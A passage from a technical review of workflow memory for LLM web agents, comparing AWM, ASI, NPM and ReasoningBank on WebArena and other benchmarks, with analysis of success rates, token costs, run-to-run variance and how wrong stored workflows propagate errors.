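Wang and colleagues suggest giving functions access to the current page while they run, so that a function could consult the model when the list of airports appears. Hajimiri and colleagues object that a function that consults the model at every sub-step loses most of its efficiency advantage. The objection is weaker if the function consults the model only when there is a real choice to make. However, the system would have to identify those choices, and a recording of a successful booking may not show them. If the recorded trip began in a city with one airport,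 the click on the list would look like any other fixed step.

A simpler solution is to end the function where the agent has to make a choice. One function would open the booking form and type the city, the agent would pick the airport, and another function would fill in the dates. But shorter functions save the agent fewer decisions.

### Checking a function by running the task again

ASI stores its workflows as Python functions and checks each one before use. After an attempt that appears successful, a language model writes a function from the agent's actions. The agent then repeats the task, starting by calling the new function. If the judge accepts the repeated attempt, the function enters the library.

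This check should be a stronger safeguard than AWM's, because AWM stores a workflow without trying it. But Hajimiri and colleagues found that the check tests the agent as much as the function. If the function fails, the agent can still finish the task by clicking and typing, and the judge then accepts the attempt and the failed function goes into the library.

The table shows how often this happened, averaged over three runs. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that each check covered one function and that every function whose first call worked went on to pass. If some of those functions were rejected, the true share would be higher.

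| Model | Site | Checks | First call failed | Passed despite that failure | Minimum share of accepted functions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Shopping | 58.0 | 33% | 69% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Reddit | 30.0 | 30% | 59% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Admin | 64.3 | 10% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Shopping | 44.3 | 72% | 54% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Reddit | 25.0 | 49% | 46% | 31% |
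| GPT-5.4-mini | Admin | 51.7 | 44% | 47% | 27% |

With GPT-5.4-mini on Shopping, more than half of the accepted functions had failed when the agent first called them. A function that fails once may work later, so the share that is permanently broken may be smaller. The agent can also recover from a failed call in later tasks, as it did during the check, which may be why ASI still completed about two percentage points more tasks than AWM in these experiments.

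The check could be stricter without a better judge. The program can reject a function if any action inside it causes an error. That would miss a function that clicks the wrong element without causing an error, so the system would also need to confirm that the page changed as expected.

Repeating the same task can also miss fixed text that should change from one task to the next. One stored function, fill_refund_request_form, always enters the complaint "It broke after just three days of use". That text was presumably right for the original task, so the function would pass if that task were repeated, but a test with a different customer's complaint would expose the mistake. SkillWeaver's tests use invented inputs where necessary, so they are more likely to catch such mistakes.

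### Why changing element numbers break functions

Many of the failures during ASI's checks come from element numbers. BrowserGym, the software that connects these agents to the browser, assigns the numbers as it reads each page. When the page reloads or updates, the same button may get a different number. This can happen even on WebArena's unchanging copies of websites, because the numbers aren't part of the sites.

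In the earlier example of the invented shop, the sort menu was [118] during the search for a dog lead and [126] during the search for a desk lamp. A function written from the dog-lead attempt might run these actions:

1. fill('21', product_name)
2. click('22')
3. select_option('118', sort_order)

When a customer wants a desk lamp, the first two actions work. The third uses a number that may now belong to another element or to none. The function might stop with an error, do nothing, or change the wrong setting. An agent reading a text workflow with the same outdated number could notice the problem, because the current page lists the sort menu under [126].

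Having the agent pass the numbers to the function doesn't solve this. The sort menu appears only after the search, so the agent can't know its number when it makes the call. Hajimiri and colleagues give an example in which a customer wanted to change the delivery address of a recent order. The agent called a function to fill in a contact form and passed it the element number 1381, copied from the example in the function's documentation. The call produced errors and the form was never sent. A plain agent on the same task added the address to the customer's address book, found that the site didn't allow changes to the order itself, and reported this.

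A more reliable function would look up an element, such as the menu labelled "Sort by", by its role and label each time it runs. This would help when a page's elements are renumbered, but not with the airport list, where every option has a clear label and the difficulty is choosing between them.

ASI's functions are also short, averaging about 2.4 actions with Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 with GPT-5.4-mini. A typical call therefore saves the agent one or two decisions, which limits the benefit of taking these risks. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* leaves open how large a function should be.

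### Reading a procedure without carrying it out

A different weakness of text is that an agent can read a procedure and still not follow it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, call this a "text-action disconnect". They argue that written instructions sometimes fail to produce the internal patterns a model needs to carry out a task, and that putting a skill into words loses information.

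Their alternative, NPM, acts directly on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It works as follows:

1. The system collects several attempts at each training task and records the model's activations for them.
2. For a new task, it finds the eight most similar training tasks. It compares their successful attempts with their failed ones, or for longer tasks the useful steps in a failed attempt with its repeated or invalid ones.
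3. From these differences, it calculates a direction v that points from failure towards success.
4. As the model generates each token, the system adds this direction to its activations h in a few layers: h̃ = h + αv. The number α sets the strength.

The direct evidence for the disconnect is one example from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent had to put two CDs in a safe but could carry only one at a time. Its text workflow described taking an object, going to the safe and repeating the process. The agent picked up one CD and tried to take another, which the game did not allow. The agent then wrote that it had the second CD, went to the safe and repeatedly tried to put that CD inside.

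The agent with NPM also tried to take both CDs, but it put the first one in the safe and went back for the second. The text-guided agent had the right procedure and didn't follow it, which is consistent with a disconnect between reading a workflow and acting on it. The example is equally consistent with the agent misreading the game's refusal and losing track of what it was carrying. Zhao and colleagues don't measure how often this disconnect occurs.

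Their broader results show that text workflows usually work better than NPM. These are average scores over four benchmarks:

| Model | No memory | Text workflows | NPM | NPM and text workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.6 | 32.7 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 34.2 | 31.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 37.9 | 36.3 | 41.9 |

Text workflows beat NPM on average with all three models. On ALFWorld, they raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 39.6% to 62.7%, so even a small model could often follow what it read. Adding NPM to the text raised the average by another two to four points. That might be because NPM helps the model follow the workflow, or because it draws on failed attempts and so adds information the text lacks.

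The results were less clear on WebShop, a simulated online shop and the closest of the four benchmarks to web browsing. With Qwen3-4B, NPM scored 48.0 and text workflows scored 45.7. With MiniCPM3-4B, text workflows alone scored 55.0, and adding NPM lowered the score to 51.2.

All three models are small, and the benchmarks don't include WebArena or Mind2Web. Stronger models may well follow written procedures more reliably, which can lead them to follow a workflow too closely, as the agent buying a ceiling light did. NPM also requires access to a model's internal activations, so a developer can't use it with a model available only through a company's service.

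### When to use each form

A function is a good choice when the agent knows every input in advance and no action depends on the result of an earlier one. Logging in and opening a customer's full order history usually meet these conditions. The routine should also recur often enough to justify writing and testing the function. The function should find elements by their labels and stop as soon as an action fails.

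Text is safer when the agent has to interpret a page partway through, for example to choose an airport, check whether a product is in stock or decide how many pages of orders to read. It is also better for a last step that is hard to undo, such as placing an order, because the agent can check the page before it clicks.

Many tasks contain both kinds of step. In the kettle example, a function could type and submit the search term. The agent could then read the results, skip the descaler and use a text workflow for the purchase.

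## How much workflows raise success, and at what cost

Workflows take up space in the agent's prompt at every step, and online induction also needs a judge and a model to write the workflows. A fair test therefore has to compare the agent with one that uses the same number of tokens but no workflows. The first tests of AWM on WebArena did not include this comparison, and they showed by far its largest gains on that benchmark.

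### The 2024 result

Wang and colleagues ran AWM through WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-4, building the workflows online, and compared it with earlier agents:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 35.5% | 5.9 |
| SteP, with 14 handwritten routines | 33.0% | – |
| BrowserGym's agent, as published | 23.5% | – |
| Pan and colleagues' agent, which retries after a judge rejects an attempt | 20.2% | 46.7 |
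| BrowserGym's agent, reading only the accessibility tree | 15.0% | 7.9 |
| WebArena's original agent | 14.9% | – |

AWM succeeded on 35.5% of tasks, compared with 23.5% for BrowserGym's published agent. This gain of 12.0 points is the 51.1% relative improvement reported in the paper's abstract. BrowserGym's agent reads each page's HTML as well as its accessibility tree, while AWM reads only the tree. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran BrowserGym's agent with the tree alone, and AWM beat that version by 20.5 points.

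That baseline of 15.0% doesn't agree with its own results for the five sites:

| Site | BrowserGym's agent, tree only | SteP | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 17.2% | 37.0% | 30.8% |
| Store administration | 14.8% | 24.0% | 29.1% |
| Forum | 20.2% | 59.0% | 50.9% |
| GitLab | 19.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| Map | 25.5% | 30.0% | 43.3% |
| Stated total | 15.0% | 33.0% | 35.5% |

AWM's gain over an agent with the same view of the page was probably nearer 16 points than 20, because the baseline's stated total of 15.0% seems too low. The baseline scored higher than that on four of the five sites. If every task belongs to one of these sites, the total could be 15.0% only if nearly all the tasks were on the administration site, which has 182 of the 812. Weighting the site scores by the number of tasks, and counting the 157 tasks outside the first four sites as map tasks, gives a total of about 19%.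 The same calculation comes within about 1.5 points of the stated totals for AWM and SteP.

The version of the paper that Wang and colleagues published at ICML in 2025 has the same table, including the 15.0%. They give the model as GPT-4o in that version, but as an older release of GPT-4 in the 2024 version. Every score is identical, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. If AWM ran on GPT-4o, part of its lead over agents that used the older model could come from the newer model. Wang and colleagues corrected the mistaken cross-domain baseline in their main Mind2Web results, but the abstract still gives the gain calculated from the old figure.

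Even the smaller gain of 12.0 points is too large to be chance on 812 tasks, where the standard error of the difference is a little over two points. AWM leads the handwritten SteP library by only 2.5 points, which could be chance, and SteP did better on three of the five sites. Still, matching a library that experts wrote specifically for these sites is impressive for a method that needs no human help.

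AWM also used two fewer steps per task on average than the BrowserGym agent. Some of that difference may come from its higher success rate, since an agent that can't find what it needs often keeps clicking until it reaches its step limit. The averages don't show how many fewer steps AWM took on tasks that both agents completed.

### Do workflows help beyond near-copies?

WebArena's templates produce many nearly identical tasks, so AWM might have gained mostly by repeating a solution with a different product name. To test this, Wang and colleagues picked one task at random from each template and ran AWM on those 197 tasks alone. It completed 33.2% of them, compared with 20.5% for BrowserGym's agent with the same input and 32.1% for SteP.

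AWM completed about 65 tasks and the plain agent about 40. The gain of 12.7 percentage points is nearly three times its standard error, which is good evidence that workflows helped with kinds of tasks other than those they came from. The success rate rose from 23.1% to 52.2% on the forum, but only from 27.3% to 31.8% on GitLab, a gain of about two tasks.

The gain is somewhat smaller than the roughly 16 points on the full benchmark, as one would expect if near-copies account for part of AWM's success there. But AWM also had fewer tasks to learn from in the smaller test, only 24 to 51 per site. On the full set of map tasks, its lead over the plain agent grew to 22.5 points after about 40 tasks, so on most sites the smaller test ended around when the memory had become most useful.

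The map curve plots the average success rate over all tasks so far, so its early values can swing widely. After ten tasks, a single success changes the average by ten points, and a run of easy tasks at the start would raise any agent's average. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, the growing gap between them is better evidence of learning than the rise in AWM's own curve. AWM's lead shrank after its peak, to 17.8 points over all tasks on the site.

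### Tests by other researchers

Later comparisons by other research groups found smaller gains. In the ReasoningBank experiments, adding AWM to a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent without memory raised its success rate on WebArena's shopping tasks by 5.4 percentage points, or about ten tasks out of 187.

In *EvoMemBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested AWM on a wider range of work, though not on WebArena. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted tasks of one kind in sequence and updated its memory after each. These averages weight their published scores by the number of tasks:

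| Kind of work | Tasks | No memory | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 200 | 45.0% | 54.5% |
| Answering questions by searching the web | 270 | 65.9% | 73.7% |
| Household tasks in ALFWorld | 200 | 67.5% | 76.5% |

The gains of eight to ten points are fairly consistent across the three kinds of work but vary much more within them. On tool tasks, AWM raised success by 20 points for both vehicle control and trading, made no difference for a file system, and completed one fewer task out of 50 for travel booking. On one set of web questions, success rose from 61.2% to 72.4%, while on the other AWM answered two more questions correctly out of 100.

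In these tests, AWM's workflow memory came eighth of 13 memory systems by average rank. Two of the systems ahead of it simply retrieve past records, one by matching words and the other by similarity of meaning. SkillWeaver, which stores functions, ranked slightly below the agent with no memory.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested memory within a single long series of requests, where the agent can lose its earlier steps when they no longer fit in the prompt. AWM raised success by only three points with room for 16,000 tokens, from 35.5% to 43.0% with 32,000, and from 45.3% to 53.1% with 64,000. With 128,000 tokens, it lowered success from 39.5% to 35.0%. An agent that can reread its whole history needs a summary less, and the added text may distract it. But the gain was small at 16,000 tokens, where more of the history was missing, so the benefit does not depend on prompt size alone.

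On a set of knowledge questions, AWM scored 46.0% on the easy ones, against 52.1% without memory, and 4.8% on the hard ones, against zero. The researchers conclude that memory helps with difficult tasks and can hurt with easy ones. But they sorted the questions by how well the agent without memory had done on them, so its scores partly reflect bad luck on the hard questions and good luck on the easy ones. Any other agent would tend to do relatively better on the hard questions and worse on the easy ones, whether or not its memory helped.

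Scores from different papers are a poor guide to which memory works best. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 52.3% success rate on WebArena for a system in which a trained model periodically rewrites the agent's memories. That is higher than the other memory systems it was compared with, and 17 points above AWM's 2024 score. But AWM used GPT-4, and an agent without memory would also have done better with *Auto-Dreamer*'s newer models than with GPT-4.

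### Workflows or more steps?

Hajimiri and colleagues test most directly whether workflow memory is worth the tokens it uses. They argue that a plain agent could use those tokens to look at more pages and take more actions. They allowed their AWM agent at most 10 steps per task and their plain agent 15. The plain agent also read slightly shorter pages, because a simple rule removed text that a page element repeated from its parent element.

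They ran each agent three times with each of three models on four WebArena sites, a total of 655 tasks per run. They left out the map site because it was unreliable. The table shows average success rates:

| Site | Gemini 3 Flash: plain | AWM | GPT-5.4-mini: plain | AWM | Qwen 3.6-27B: plain | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 47.8% | 41.2% | 38.5% | 29.9% | 46.0% | 41.4% |
| Reddit | 47.5% | 47.5% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 44.3% | 43.1% |
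| Admin | 55.7% | 47.4% | 35.9% | 32.2% | 50.7% | 46.2% |
| GitLab | 29.1% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 17.2% | 28.1% | 23.3% |
| All 655 tasks | 44.8% | 39.3% | 32.7% | 27.0% | 42.1% | 38.0% |
| Thousands of tokens per task | 73.6 | 99.3 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 95.5 | 115.0 |

AWM didn't beat the plain agent on any site with any model, and tied it only on Reddit with Gemini 3 Flash. Across all tasks, its success rate was four to six points lower. It also used more tokens with two of the models and about the same number with the third. ASI and ReasoningBank also had lower average success rates than the plain agent with all three models.

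An obvious objection is that the plain agent had 50% more steps. Hajimiri and colleagues tested the two changes to the plain agent separately with Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over the four sites and weighted by the number of tasks, their results were:

| Agent | Step limit | Shortened pages | Success | Thousands of tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | No | 41.4% | 72.7 |
| Plain | 10 | Yes | 42.6% | 63.9 |
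| Plain | 15 | No | 45.4% | 82.7 |
| Plain | 15 | Yes | 44.8% | 73.6 |
| AWM | 10 | No | 39.3% | 99.3 |

The agents in the first and last rows had the same step limit and the same pages, and differed only in the workflow memory. AWM's success rate was 2.1 points lower than the plain agent's, and it used 37% more tokens. It did worse on Shopping (41.2% against 45.8%), Admin (47.4% against 48.7%) and GitLab (24.4% against 27.2%), but better on Reddit (47.5% against 45.3%). The plain agent's extra steps therefore explain more than half of its lead in the main comparison, but with this model AWM would have done worse even if the plain agent had not had them.

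AWM with Qwen 3.6-27B has results for a 15-step limit on three sites. The additional steps raised its success rate by 0.5 to 1.3 points per site. Across those sites, it completed 44.5% of tasks, compared with 47.4% for the plain agent with the same step limit. AWM also used about 46% more tokens, partly because the plain agent was given shorter pages. Hajimiri and colleagues shortened AWM's pages only on Shopping, which saved it three or four thousand tokens per task. With the shorter pages, its success rate rose by two points with Gemini 3 Flash and fell by two with Qwen.

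Workflows came closest to being worth their extra tokens on Reddit, which was also the site with the fewest workflows from failed attempts. With ten steps, the plain agent was slightly behind AWM. It caught up at 15 steps and then moved ahead, improving until about 25 steps and still using fewer tokens than AWM did with ten. A comparison at ten steps alone would have favoured AWM, even though the plain agent could match its result with fewer tokens if given more steps.

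Hajimiri and colleagues also tested the agents on WorkArena-L1, a set of 33 types of office task on ServiceNow's business software, such as filling in forms and sorting lists. With Qwen 3.6-27B, the plain agent succeeded 55.6% of the time and AWM 53.5%, a difference of two attempts out of 99. Here AWM used slightly fewer tokens, about 103,000 per task compared with 109,000. Judging by the results, each of the three runs included every task type once. If so, AWM could never reuse a workflow on a second task of the same type, where it should help most.

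### Why the gain disappeared

Workflows helped an agent with GPT-4 in 2024 and slightly hindered one with Gemini 3 Flash in 2026. The two studies share four sites, so their results can be put side by side, again weighted by the number of tasks:

| Study | Plain agent | AWM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | 17.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with ten steps, 2026 | 41.4% | 39.3% |

The plain agent improved by about 24 points and AWM by only about five. Hajimiri and colleagues think newer models can already plan and navigate well enough that they no longer need much of the help earlier systems had to supply. For example, telling a model to type a product name into the search box helps little if it can already use a typical online shop.

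Better models are probably only part of the explanation. AWM scored lower with Gemini 3 Flash than with GPT-4 on the forum (47.5% against 50.9%) and on GitLab (24.4% against 31.8%). The newer model seems unlikely to be worse at using these sites, so the two studies must differ in other ways that affect the scores, such as the prompts or the number of steps allowed.

Hajimiri and colleagues also suggest that workflow memory hurts weaker models more, because they write poorer workflows and are less able to ignore them. AWM fell furthest behind the plain agent with GPT-5.4-mini, the least successful of the three models. But the gap was almost as large with Gemini 3 Flash (5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for GPT-5.4-mini). Their suggestion also doesn't fit easily with the 2024 result, in which a much weaker model gained a great deal.

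### Where the tokens go

The cost of a task with workflow memory has three parts. If the agent takes n steps, each prompt has c tokens without workflows, the workflows add w tokens to each prompt, and judging and induction take m tokens per task, then:

Total = n(c + w) + m

On Shopping with Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent with ten steps and full pages used 48,000 tokens per task, and AWM used 70,800. The difference breaks down as follows:

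1. The extra cost is 70,800 − 48,000 = 22,800 tokens.
2. Judging and induction took about 6,300 of these.
3. The other 16,500 came almost entirely from the agent's own prompts, which contained the workflows at every step.

So nearly three quarters of the extra cost would remain even if judging and induction were free. Hajimiri and colleagues point out that using a cheaper model for those jobs can't remove this remaining cost, because the cost of each step grows with the amount of text in the memory.

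In the 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues put AWM's additional token use at 10.8%. The figure is this low mostly because they divided the tokens for judging and induction by the tokens AWM's agent used, which already included the workflows. The same calculation for Hajimiri and colleagues' Shopping runs gives 6,300 / 64,500, or about 10%, although AWM used 47% more tokens in those runs than an agent without workflows.

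Wang and colleagues' table of token use also looks unreliable in places. It lists the judge's average input as 306.8 tokens, exactly the same as the input for induction, although an agent's prompt for a single step had 5,663. It also lists 5.9 judge calls per task, which is the number of steps, although the method calls the judge only once, at the end. Their total of 2,299 tokens per task for judging may still be about right, since judging took about 2,500 in the ReasoningBank experiments.

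Workflows can also save tokens by reducing the number of steps. With GPT-4, AWM used 5.9 steps per task at about 5,715 tokens each, plus about 3,600 tokens for judging and induction, or about 37,400 in all. The plain agent took 7.9 steps, so it would have used fewer tokens only if its prompts averaged less than about 4,730 tokens. For that to be true, workflows would have had to add almost 1,000 tokens to each of AWM's prompts. AWM had only about seven workflows available per task in that study, so it may well have saved tokens overall.

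On Shopping in 2026, the memory grew to about 37 workflows by the end of a run. This gave agents more text to read, and any steps the workflows saved did not make up for it.

Price isn't proportional to the total number of tokens. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, but they matter little here because both agents wrote only about 500 tokens per task on Shopping. Some providers also charge less for text that repeats the start of an earlier prompt. The workflow text stays the same throughout a task, so putting it at the start of the prompt could reduce its price considerably with those providers. A plain agent's standing instructions would also get the discount, but they are shorter.

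### How much can one run show?

If an agent completes 45% of 187 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 187), or about 3.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two such agents tested on separate samples of that size is about 5.1 points, as large as many of the gains papers report for a new form of memory. Agents in these studies attempt the same tasks, so comparing them task by task removes some of this error, but papers usually publish only the totals.

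That calculation concerns the choice of tasks. Results also vary when the same agent repeats the same tasks. Models give slightly different answers even at settings meant to prevent this, and pages sometimes load slowly or fail. On Shopping, Hajimiri and colleagues counted how many tasks each agent completed in at least one of its three runs and how many in all three. The last column gives the difference as a number of tasks:

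| Model | Agent | Average | At least one run | All three runs | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Plain, 15 steps | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.2% | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AWM | 41.2% | 47.1% | 35.8% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain, 15 steps | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | AWM | 29.9% | 37.4% | 21.4% | 30 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | Plain, 15 steps | 46.0% | 54.0% | 38.5% | 29 |
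| Qwen 3.6-27B | AWM | 41.4% | 49.7% | 33.2% | 31 |

Between 11% and 19% of the tasks had mixed results across runs, though the totals varied much less. AWM had about as many mixed results as the plain agent, so its written routines did not seem to make it more consistent.

Comparing two agents on a single run each can rank them in the wrong order. On Reddit with GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent scored 38.7%, 35.9% and 29.3% in three runs, while AWM scored 30.2%, 30.2% and 28.3%. With one run each, the plain agent could have led by about ten points or trailed AWM by about one.

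The overall result is much firmer than that example suggests. In eight of the 12 combinations of site and model, the plain agent's worst run was better than AWM's best. If the two agents were equally good, this would happen in about one in 20 combinations. Three of the four exceptions were on Reddit. In the fourth, Admin with Qwen, the plain agent's worst run tied with AWM's best. The repeated runs are good evidence that the plain agent with 15 steps does better on these tasks, but they can't show how the agents would compare on other websites.

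Repeating a run also doesn't show how task order affects an online memory. Wang and colleagues note that WebArena's tasks have to stay in their original order because they change the state of the sites. This makes it hard to test whether AWM would learn more from a different order. On Mind2Web they could vary the order, and step success was between 45.6% and 45.9% for random, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders. However, each website had fewer than 20 tasks, so a bad start had few later tasks to affect.

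### When could workflows be worth it?

Hajimiri and colleagues' results apply to a fairly narrow set of conditions. They matched budgets only approximately, because they could set only the number of steps, and a step uses more of the budget on some tasks than on others. They tested small and mid-sized models, and only one of them on WorkArena. Their results also lack the map site, where AWM had its second-largest gain in 2024. Stronger models may need workflows even less, but they may also write better ones and more reliably ignore those that don't fit. In the CONTRAMEM experiments, AWM's workflows helped GPT-5.5 considerably on search tasks, though not on execution tasks, so strong models can still benefit.

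The benchmarks also offer few chances for memory to help, because most WebArena tasks are self-contained and an agent seldom needs something it learned from many earlier ones. Hajimiri and colleagues expect workflow memory to compare better when tasks are more alike, the agent is used for longer, or the site offers stable functions to build on. A company whose agent files the same kind of expense claim thousands of times would meet the first two conditions.

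The comparison covers only memories that agents build during use. A company that prepared a small, fixed set of workflows offline would avoid the 6,300 tokens per Shopping task used for judging and induction, but it would save more tokens by keeping the set small.

If the Shopping memory grew steadily to 37 workflows, it held about 19 on average, and these added 16,500 tokens per task, or roughly 870 each. Seven workflows would then add about 6,000 tokens to a task that uses 48,000 without them. Raising the plain agent's limit on Shopping from ten steps to 15 would use the same 6,000 tokens. That change raised its success rate by 1.4 points, or fewer than three tasks out of 187, and seven good workflows might well raise it more.

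Workflows would be harder to justify on Admin. Raising the limit from ten steps to 15 used about 16,000 more tokens per task but increased the success rate from 48.7% to 57.1%. Many of those tasks evidently failed because the agent ran out of steps, so a developer would do better to raise the limit first and then test whether workflows add anything.

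## How a wrong workflow affects later tasks

A wrong workflow does harm only when an agent reads it during a later task and acts on it. Researchers call this error propagation. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a further possibility, error reproduction, in which that attempt becomes the source of a new memory entry with the same mistake. The evidence from web agents consists mainly of individual cases and average scores. Most of the controlled experiments used agents for other tasks, such as predicting a car's path or doing household tasks in a text game.

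### A routine that leaves out a condition

Hajimiri and colleagues describe a WebArena task in which an agent buying a ceiling light followed a workflow called "Buy the highest-rated product". The workflow had two steps, sorting the products and clicking the top result. Its name matched the start of the request almost word for word, but its steps didn't cover ties or the customer's budget of more than $1,000.

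Suppose that the sorted list began with these lights (the figures are invented):

| Position | Rating | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 stars | $240 |
| 2 | 5 stars | $1,150 |
| 3 | 4 stars | $1,400 |

The workflow leads the agent to the first light, which is too cheap, instead of the second, which the customer wanted. The two lights have the same rating, so their order is arbitrary.

The stored steps would be correct for a customer who mentioned only the rating, in a category with one product clearly rated highest. The workflow may therefore have come from a successful attempt, which even a perfect judge would have accepted. In another stored shopping workflow, the agent finds a price range by sorting the products, reversing the order and going to the last page. The steps don't include checking whether the shop offers both sort directions, whether a filter is hiding some products, or whether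 the agent can reach the last page from where it is. Each missing check causes an error only in tasks where it would have found a problem.

This case is a single run. The plain agent that bought the right light also had up to 15 steps instead of ten and read slightly shorter pages. The workflow seems the most likely cause of the different outcomes, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Storing the missing condition as a separate warning can also cause errors. In another example from Hajimiri and colleagues, an agent using ReasoningBank had to list the five best-selling products of 2023. It was distracted by a retrieved lesson about handling ties in rankings, which might have helped the agent buying the light. It concentrated on breaking ties and got the fourth and fifth products wrong. A plain agent read the same report and listed all five correctly.

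ReasoningBank's agents mentioned their retrieved lessons 8 to 12 times per task on average. They mentioned at least one lesson in over 95% of tasks with Gemini and over 75% with GPT-5.4-mini. Hajimiri and colleagues conclude that the lessons steer the agent. The counts probably overstate the lessons' influence, because ReasoningBank's prompt requires the agent to say at each step whether it will use each lesson.

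### Following a workflow that does not fit the page

A workflow can also be correct and complete but wrong for the page the agent is on. Wang and colleagues think agents have trouble telling when to depart from a workflow, which would explain why AWM lowered action F1 on Mind2Web while raising step success.

Some arithmetic on the GPT-4 results for familiar websites shows how both can be true. A successful step has an action F1 of 100%, so the remainder of the average must come from the unsuccessful steps:

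| Agent | Action F1 | Step success | Average action F1 on unsuccessful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 60.6% | 36.2% | (60.6 − 36.2) / 63.8 = 38% |
| AWM, whole trajectories | 57.0% | 43.4% | (57.0 − 43.4) / 56.6 = 24% |
| AWM, model-written workflows | 57.3% | 45.1% | (57.3 − 45.1) / 54.9 = 22% |

The agent with workflows got more steps entirely right, but when it chose the wrong element, it usually chose the wrong operation too. We would expect this from an agent that copies the next line of a workflow, such as typing a city, when the page requires a click somewhere else. Part of the drop in the last column arises because AWM corrected steps where MindAct had the right operation but the wrong element. Those corrections can't explain the fall in overall action F1, because they would leave it unchanged.

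The middle row shows that the fall occurs even when no model rewrites the trajectories. The cause could be the agent imitating examples of any kind, or the prompt format, which AWM took from Synapse. Testing an agent with the same prompt and no examples would distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

The GPT-4 baseline also comes from only 50 tasks, so the 3.3-point difference could be due to chance. However, action F1 fell with GPT-3.5 too, from 56.6% to 52.8%. On unfamiliar websites, action F1 fell from 51.1% to 46.2% with workflows that Wang and colleagues picked at random from other sites in the same domain. Those workflows should fit the page less often, so the larger fall supports their explanation.

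### How closely do agents follow past examples?

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how errors in memory affect later tasks, using three agents that don't browse the web. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take, and the CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent stores past tasks with its own outputs and retrieves the one to four most similar as examples for a new task. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

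Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding to the memory. All the agents started with 100 or 180 examples. The strict filter replaces human review with a comparison of each output to the known answer.

| What enters the memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
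| Attempts that pass the strict filter | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

AgentDriver performed worse after storing every attempt than it did with no learning, and its performance stayed below the starting level even when a language model filtered the attempts.

With the language model as the filter, EHRAgent nearly doubled its accuracy compared with the fixed memory, even though most of the entries it added were wrong. It answered about 750 of 2,392 questions correctly but added about 1,780 entries to its memory, so even if every correct answer was stored, at least 1,030 of the new entries, or 58%, were wrong. A wrong program may still contain useful parts, such as the correct database table names. EHRAgent also reads four examples at a time, so a good one can outweigh a bad one, while AgentDriver reads only one.

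Xiong and colleagues also measured how similar each new task was to the retrieved one, and how similar the agent's output was to the stored output. The two similarities rose together, which they call the experience-following property. They found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

This correlation doesn't by itself show that agents copy. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so a good agent without memory would show some of the same correlation. Xiong and colleagues also plotted running averages, and any two quantities that increase as the memory grows will appear closely linked in such a plot.

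The better evidence comes from an experiment that kept the same retrieved example for each AgentDriver task but replaced the agent's stored path with the correct one. The agent did worse with its own paths from the start, and the gap widened over time both when every attempt entered the memory and when the language model filtered them. With the strict filter, the gap gradually closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths. In a separate test, adding noise to the starting examples made performance drop rapidly within 500 tasks.

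These experiments show that errors in memory can cause later failures, at least for an agent that reads a single numerical example. A web agent has more chances to notice a mismatch because it reads the current page alongside the workflow.

Some records can mislead an agent even though they closely resemble the new task, a problem Xiong and colleagues call misaligned experience replay. The ceiling light is a web example. When Xiong and colleagues used the strict filter to remove records that had repeatedly preceded poor results, EHRAgent's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a language model decided what to remove, the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. An unreliable judge can therefore do harm both by admitting bad records and by removing good ones.

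### How a deleted mistake can return

An agent that follows a wrong workflow leaves behind a trajectory containing the wrong actions. The ceiling-light case could continue like this:

1. The agent follows "Buy the highest-rated product" and buys the $240 light.
2. The last page confirms the purchase, and the judge accepts the attempt.
3. Induction turns the trajectory into a new workflow, "Buy a ceiling light", which says to search, sort and click the top result.
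4. A developer notices the original mistake and deletes "Buy the highest-rated product".
5. The next agent reads "Buy a ceiling light" and again ignores the price.

Deleting the first workflow leaves the second unchanged. If the system also keeps trajectories, it can derive the same mistake again from the record of the purchase, even after someone has deleted both workflows. AWM's published procedure uses each online trajectory for induction only once, so its main risk is that the second workflow remains after the first is deleted.

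AWM's zip-code workflow reused the steps from its workflow for finding a place. Those steps were correct, but if they had contained a mistake, the zip-code workflow could have contained it too.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou break the process into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the trajectories used for a new rule include one from an agent that had read a harmful rule. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then harmful too, and η the chance that such a rule enters the memory. The chance of storing a harmful successor each time the system writes a rule is then:

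q × α × η

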